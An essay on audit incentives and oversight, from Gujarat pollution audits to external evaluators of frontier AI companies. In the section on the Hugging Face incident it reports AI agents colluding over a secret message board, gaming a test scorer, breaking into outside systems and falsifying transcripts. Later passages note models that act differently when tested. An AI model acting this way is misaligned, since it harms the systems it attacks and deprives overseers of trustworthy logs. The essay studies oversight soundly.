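The circle fails if the three guards agree to share the treasure. Hurwicz accepts that some rules, such as Prohibition, are unenforceable. His argument shows that the regress isn't inevitable, but not that any particular system of oversight works.

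### How an imperfect checker can be enough

Suppose an auditor can earn €2 million in future fees by overlooking a platform's violation, and will pay a €10 million penalty if anyone finds out. Honesty is the better choice when:

probability of detection × €10 million > €2 million

The auditor therefore stays honest if the probability of detection is above 20%. Suppose the regulator hires a checker who re-examines some of the audits and recognises 80% of the lenient ones. If the checker examines a share q of all audits, the probability of detection is 0.8 × q, which exceeds 20% when q is above 25%. The auditor still has a reason to be honest even if the checker skips almost three quarters of the audits and misses a fifth of the lenient ones among the rest.

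The result depends heavily on the penalty. With a €3 million penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67%, and the checker would have to examine more than 83% of audits. If the penalty were less than €2 million, no amount of checking would be enough.

The example also assumes that the auditor cares only about money, knows the odds and can't avoid paying. The checker has to choose audits unpredictably and never accuse an honest auditor. If the checker wrongly condemned 10% of the honest audits it examined, honest auditors would risk punishment too, and the share it had to examine would rise to about 29% (0.2 ÷ 0.7).

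The most doubtful assumption is that the auditor can't bribe the checker. An auditor who faces a €10 million penalty could offer a lot of money, so the checker also needs something to lose. The chain of checkers can end with someone who gains by exposing a failure, such as a rival, a journalist or an opposition politician.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that better incentives make auditors more honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have auditors measure their emissions. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

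But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

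1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. These second, independent inspections of a sample of an auditor's findings are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

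Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The results for soot and dust from the plants' boilers are especially striking:

| Readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | In auditors' reports | In back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of soot and dust readings as above the limit, while back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, and the new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported fewer plants as compliant under the new one, so the improvement wasn't only due to better auditors choosing to take part.

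Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, but it often threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity.

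The estimate is somewhat fragile because a few very dirty plants under the old system raise it. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They warn that the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if the experiment had lasted longer.

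In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random throughout the state, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed price for the audit.

Some platform audits could work in the same way. A second team could look up a sample of advertisements in a platform's archive, or test whether changing a setting changes the feed. But assessing how well a platform manages risks to elections takes judgment, so a back-checker may not be able to tell whether the first auditor was lenient or honestly disagreed.

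Random assignment would have stopped X from replacing a critical auditor with one it chose. It would be harder to arrange for platforms than for factories, because few firms do these audits and a new auditor needs time to learn how a platform works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

### What happened in financial auditing

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that concealed its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen employees destroyed documents as investigators began to examine Enron. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

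Andersen had far more to lose than Enron's fees, so by the simple arithmetic above it should have been strict with Enron. One likely reason it wasn't is that the people who managed the Enron account benefited directly from keeping the client, while the whole firm bore the risk. A penalty on an audit firm may do little to prevent lax audits unless it also affects the partners who sign the reports.

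In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The same law banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients. It also made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

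The inspections probably improve audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some of these auditors were in countries that refused to admit American inspectors. Those the PCAOB could inspect more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and doubts about whether clients would survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These are indirect measures of quality, and countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but all three results are consistent with better audits.

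Inspectors still find many poor audits. The PCAOB reported that 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, had serious deficiencies. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because the inspectors deliberately choose many risky ones.

Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. Current and former PCAOB employees helped senior KPMG staff obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the firm reviewed those files in advance. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams. Inspections don't deter auditors who know which audits will be inspected. More recently, Albert notes, the British regulator fined BDO, X's current auditor, £6.5 million for faking audit evidence in a case unrelated to X.

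### Credit ratings and Facebook's privacy controls

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to huge numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

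Bad forecasts of house prices explain some of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that fees mattered too. In one, an agency's internal monitoring staff judged complex securities more accurately than the team responsible for the ratings business. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

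In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to some of these securities, a change similar to the Gujarat reform. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

Facebook's privacy assessments had a similar weakness. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to have an outside professional assess its privacy controls every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the controls had operated effectively in the two years up to February 2017. The Guardian had reported in December 2015, during that period, that Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from Facebook users.

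PwC may still have been honest. It was assessing whether Facebook's controls worked as Facebook had described them, and the controls could pass that test without stopping an app developer from passing on data. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray criticises such assessments for relying on companies' own claims about their practices.

When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed the rules for the company's assessors. They must now do their own sampling and testing and can't rely mainly on what managers tell them. Facebook still chooses and pays the assessors, but the FTC must now approve its choice and can remove them.

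### California's rules for AI auditors

Farley and Lansang draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should require AI audits and oversee the auditors. California has adopted part of this approach. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, though neither requires companies to be audited.

AB 1405 will prohibit unregistered auditors from offering or conducting certain AI audits from 1 January 2029. It covers audits of the controls and procedures that a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the official summary, describe the main duties of registered auditors:

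- They may not audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months.
- They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.
- They must describe the limitations of each audit in their report.
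- They may not punish employees for protected whistleblowing.

Anyone can report misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

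SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, it takes effect on 1 January and requires these organisations to be independent of the companies they assess. They must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on funding that might affect their independence. Virginia enacted a framework for similar organisations in April 2026, as LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) records.

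An executive order of 18 September 2026 brought some deadlines forward. The agency must publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors that year. Mondaq gives two different deadlines for the register, 1 May and 1 December.

The new laws include few of the features that made Gujarat's auditors more honest:

| Gujarat experiment | California |
|---|---|
| Researchers assign auditors at random | Companies can choose their auditors |
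| Auditors get a fixed fee from a central pool | No common pool or fixed fee |
| An independent team repeats 20% of the readings | The agency can investigate suspected violations, but the official summary mentions no routine back-checks |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration |
| The regulator receives every report | The company receives the report |

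Registration and limits on conflicts of interest resemble the safeguards Gujarat already had when its auditors were inventing readings. They are worth having, but they probably won't make auditors much stricter by themselves. The ten-year record rule may be the most useful, because it would let the agency re-examine a random sample of old audits if it decided to start back-checks.

SB 813 also gives companies a new reason to want a favourable report. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. A company that expects to use its audit in court may prefer a lenient auditor. But the victim's lawyers will have a strong incentive to find mistakes in the audit, though only after the harm has happened.

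Legislators weakened both proposals before they passed. An earlier version of AB 1405 banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final summary mentions only a ban during the audit. Under an earlier version of SB 813, a state commission would have written the audit standards, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The software industry group BSA opposed a later version, partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent and credible.

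Back-checks would also cost money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running a 2025 version of the register at $5 million to $10 million a year. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but nobody has comparable figures for AI audits.

### AI systems as auditors

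Human auditors can examine only a small part of what a large AI system does. Another AI system can check far more, as Karvonen and colleagues showed with automated investigations that cost $1 to $2 each. At that price, an auditor could run 10,000 investigations for $10,000 to $20,000 and repeat them after every major update. An AI checker also has no financial interest in getting its contract renewed, although the company that builds or configures it might have one.

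The main danger is that the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, or as the other checkers. The share of problems that two checkers both miss is:

share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers in a month, and each of two AI checkers catches 90% of them. The first checker misses 100. If the checkers' errors are independent, the second catches 90 of those and 10 get through. If the second misses half of the 100 that the first missed, 50 get through. If both miss exactly the same answers, all 100 get through, and a company that assumed independence would claim to catch 99% of harmful answers when it caught only 90%.

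AI models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of benchmark results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Developers have since replaced the models tested, but both studies found that more capable models tended to make more similar errors.

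Predictable errors also undermine deterrence. In the earlier example, a checker that examined every audit would need to catch only a little over 20% of the lenient ones, provided that auditors couldn't tell which ones it would catch. If they learned that the software always missed one kind of leniency, they could practise that kind without risk.

An auditor can reduce the problem by using AI checkers built on models from different developers and by planting known violations to see which ones the checkers miss. People should also review a random sample of the answers the checkers approved, not only those they flagged. If the reviewers find nothing harmful in a large sample, the checkers probably let few harmful answers through, provided that the reviewers can recognise harm.

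### Courts, legislatures and the press

An honest audit achieves little if the regulator ignores it. Manufacturers in Gujarat sued to end the audit scheme and complained that the regulator had never done anything with the reports. The state's High Court ruled against them in 2010 but ordered the regulator to act on the reports so that the data would not "collect dust" in its archives, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

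Other public bodies can repeat a regulator's work. The New York State Comptroller re-examined hiring audits and found possible violations that New York City's enforcement agency had missed.

Journalists and campaigners often depend on public records laws. In 2015 The Wall Street Journal could report that FTC staff had recommended suing Google because the agency had accidentally released part of an internal report in response to a records request. A privacy group obtained a redacted copy of PwC's assessment of Facebook through a similar request.

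These overseers have their own interests. Courts can act only on the cases that people bring, and newspapers prefer scandals to routine failures. Legislators may weaken a regulator for political reasons. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and can remove them. It forced out the chair in 2021 and again in 2025, each time after a change of president.

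A regulator that rechecked AI or platform audits in confidence could still publish how many it rechecked, how often it disagreed with the auditor, and what it did about the disagreements. None of this would reveal a company's trade secrets.

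## Outside evaluators at the companies building the most advanced AI

In the United States, the companies that build the most advanced AI models still largely choose who may examine them, what evaluators see and how much of it they can publish. Outside evaluators had more access in 2026 than before, but mostly with the companies' permission.

### Who examines the companies

Evaluators are outside bodies that test a model's abilities and behaviour, with or without legal standing as auditors. The best known are small:

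- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems.
- Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for analysing how models behave.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release, by agreement with the developers.
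- Commercial firms include Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, and the security company CrowdStrike.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. A few projects with government institutes had tried deeper access, such as to a model's chain of thought or to internal documents. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts and examined a model once, and companies often updated their systems without inviting them back.

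Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money. METR's policy is not to take payment from a company for an independent assessment, which removes the incentive that made Gujarat's auditors lenient. But an evaluator that refuses fees can still lose access if a company dislikes its report. The UK institute is publicly funded but can also lose access, because British law doesn't require developers to let it in.

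### What different levels of audit could establish

Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper for AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers of an audit can tell how much to rely on it:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a little internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, secret training runs, any deliberate concealment |
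| 2. Moderate | Months; samples of logs, safety documents, records of decisions, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no large training run that it didn't disclose | Sabotaged monitoring tools, collusion between several parties |
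| 4. Very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Suppose a company claims that none of its models has broken out of its test environment during training. At the first level, the auditor would mostly have to take the company's word for it. At the second, the auditor could search a sample of the training logs, and at the third, the auditor could monitor every large training run as it happened.

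Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing. The main obstacles are technical and organisational. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. They expected level 2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 with heavy investment.

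The scale is useful because it shows what a clean result leaves open, unlike the DSA's "positive" and "negative" conclusions. It also ties access to independence. At level 3, the auditor's funding must come from someone other than the company, much as it did in Gujarat. But the levels don't supply a standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough, which an auditor would need even with perfect access. Several of the paper's many authors also work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably do some of these audits.

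### METR's review of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. This is the most detailed example so far of outsiders investigating a serious incident inside an AI company.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but the data had gaps and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. OpenAI let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought. METR took no payment. OpenAI did cover the cost of the AI models METR used for the analysis, about $400,000 at list prices, according to readers of the full report commenting on *Brief independent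 investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

OpenAI revealed at a security conference on 5 August that the agents communicated through a secret message board. Three weeks later it published a 37-page report, on the same day that METR and Redwood published their 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* says that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the agents' reasoning, while METR's does quote it.

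That reasoning was the evidence for some of the most important findings. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises them:

- About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, used the message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.
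- Agents had deliberately falsified some of the recorded output in more than 7% of the transcripts. The cases that the investigators saw were easy to spot.
- Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

The third finding was that the agents under investigation had tried to alter the transcripts that investigators would later rely on. This should worry any auditor who works from logs, although the investigators saw no sign that the agents had changed the original source of the transcripts.

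OpenAI's agreement with the investigators limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July. They therefore didn't examine:

- the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May;
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how far the security breach extended; or
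- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without it, the investigators could read agents' stated reasons for joining the attack but couldn't change the conditions to see whether the agents behaved differently.

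Time was also limited. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, or less than seven minutes for each of the 1,300 transcripts. The evaluators handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's comment that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

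According to the LessWrong discussion, the investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a misleading description, and the AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that the omission was deliberate, but it is a practical example of the danger that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks.

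OpenAI could also redact the report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The investigation's narrow scope probably kept more from the public than any redaction did. One LessWrong commenter argues that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could refuse to invite METR next time. That is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but the report embarrassed OpenAI, so it is hard to argue that METR went easy on the company.

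METR has since called on companies to log incidents like this one systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally like independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, these investigations.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow its rival Anthropic and let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published later that month, explains why such access matters. Evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. That testing couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend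 on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses a model.

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly accept such delays because announcing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company ignored its own rules.

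Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, in the Indian Express, quotes his reply, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Korbak believes he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

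In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors.

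Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Both could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to evaluators can still tell them more than the rules allow. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. The three researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that this was already happening, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

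### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
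| METR | Looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on tasks | It covers one training run and is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
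| Goodfire | Analyses models' internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Evaluators will have access to much more than customers do. Apollo can question intermediate versions of a model and examine training data and the model's reasoning during training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

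Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides workspace and devices. OpenAI must approve each team member. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

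The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that drove the July attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

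Apollo has a different restriction. It says it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Both evaluators may tell the public how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can report when OpenAI declined to confirm something. This safeguard is valuable because it should let readers distinguish a question with a reassuring answer from one the evaluator couldn't investigate. Most of the DSA audits were much less candid.

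Critics say this is far from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

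Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but he thinks they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. This seems right. Apollo's four months and its access to training records come close to level 2 on AVERI's scale, but a level 2 audit would also include interviews across the company and records of how it makes decisions. Goodfire's work looks to Mowshowitz more like a contract to improve OpenAI's models. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

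### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors the abilities and behaviour of its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking or entering other systems.
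2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Eastland explains in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it was still a change of position for his administration. Officials had distrusted the leading evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The usual worry about audit capture is that evaluators will be too lenient, but an evaluator who already believes AI is very dangerous might be too ready to find danger.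 Publishing methods and evidence would help with both problems, which is another reason to keep redactions to a minimum.

The administration and the companies set deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the White House's account of them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce its internal controls.
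- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will examine. It would also choose its own auditor and could define controls that are easy to satisfy. Auditors of platforms under the DSA had similar trouble when they adopted the platforms' own definitions.

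Earlier voluntary pledges have a mixed record. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to promise outside security testing, among other things. After Trump won the 2024 election, only some of the 16 companies FedScoop contacted said explicitly that they would keep their promises (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). The new accord may already have had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its agreements with evaluators.

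### Audits and inspections that companies can't refuse

American law is slowly moving toward mandatory audits. Illinois's SB 315 will require developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act is still only a proposal. California's register of AI auditors won't require anyone to hire one, and the state's SB 53 relies on what developers publish and report.

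The EU has had stronger powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents don't show whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

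These powers address the biggest weakness of the arrangements at OpenAI, because the company can't set the scope of an evaluation or decline to invite an inspector back. But the Act only allows the Commission to evaluate models and doesn't require it to do so regularly. Its inspectors would also need the same scarce skills that METR and Apollo have.

Lawsuits can also force disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to produce internal messages that none of its evaluators are allowed to read.

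### Too few people and too many transcripts

Even evaluators with legal powers would have far more material than they could read. Suppose that an agent seriously misbehaves in one of every 100,000 transcripts from a training run. Someone who reads n transcripts at random has this chance of seeing at least one case:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

If about one transcript in 100,000 contains suspicious behavior, evaluators who read 10,000 chosen at random have about a 10% chance of finding a case. To reach 95%, they would have to read about 300,000, which at five minutes each would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. They therefore have to rely on AI models to search for suspicious cases, and should plant known examples among the transcripts to measure how often the models miss them.

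Small organisations may also struggle to protect what companies show them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers used a researcher's badly secured app to steal a key to its account for publicly available models. They could also have accessed some sensitive model output, though METR believes they didn't see it. A company can reasonably cite such lapses when it limits access. Working on the company's premises and equipment, as Transluce does, reduces the risk but gives the company more control over what evaluators can do.

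Test results can also be misleading because some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Evaluators can partly compensate by examining records of ordinary use inside the company. Apollo's agreement allows this for selected models and periods.

Companies release new models so quickly that an evaluation may describe a model few people still use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that every audit should state the assumptions behind its conclusions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds, for example because the company has retrained the model or removed a safeguard. For this to work, the company would have to report such changes promptly, or the auditor would need continuous access to detect them.
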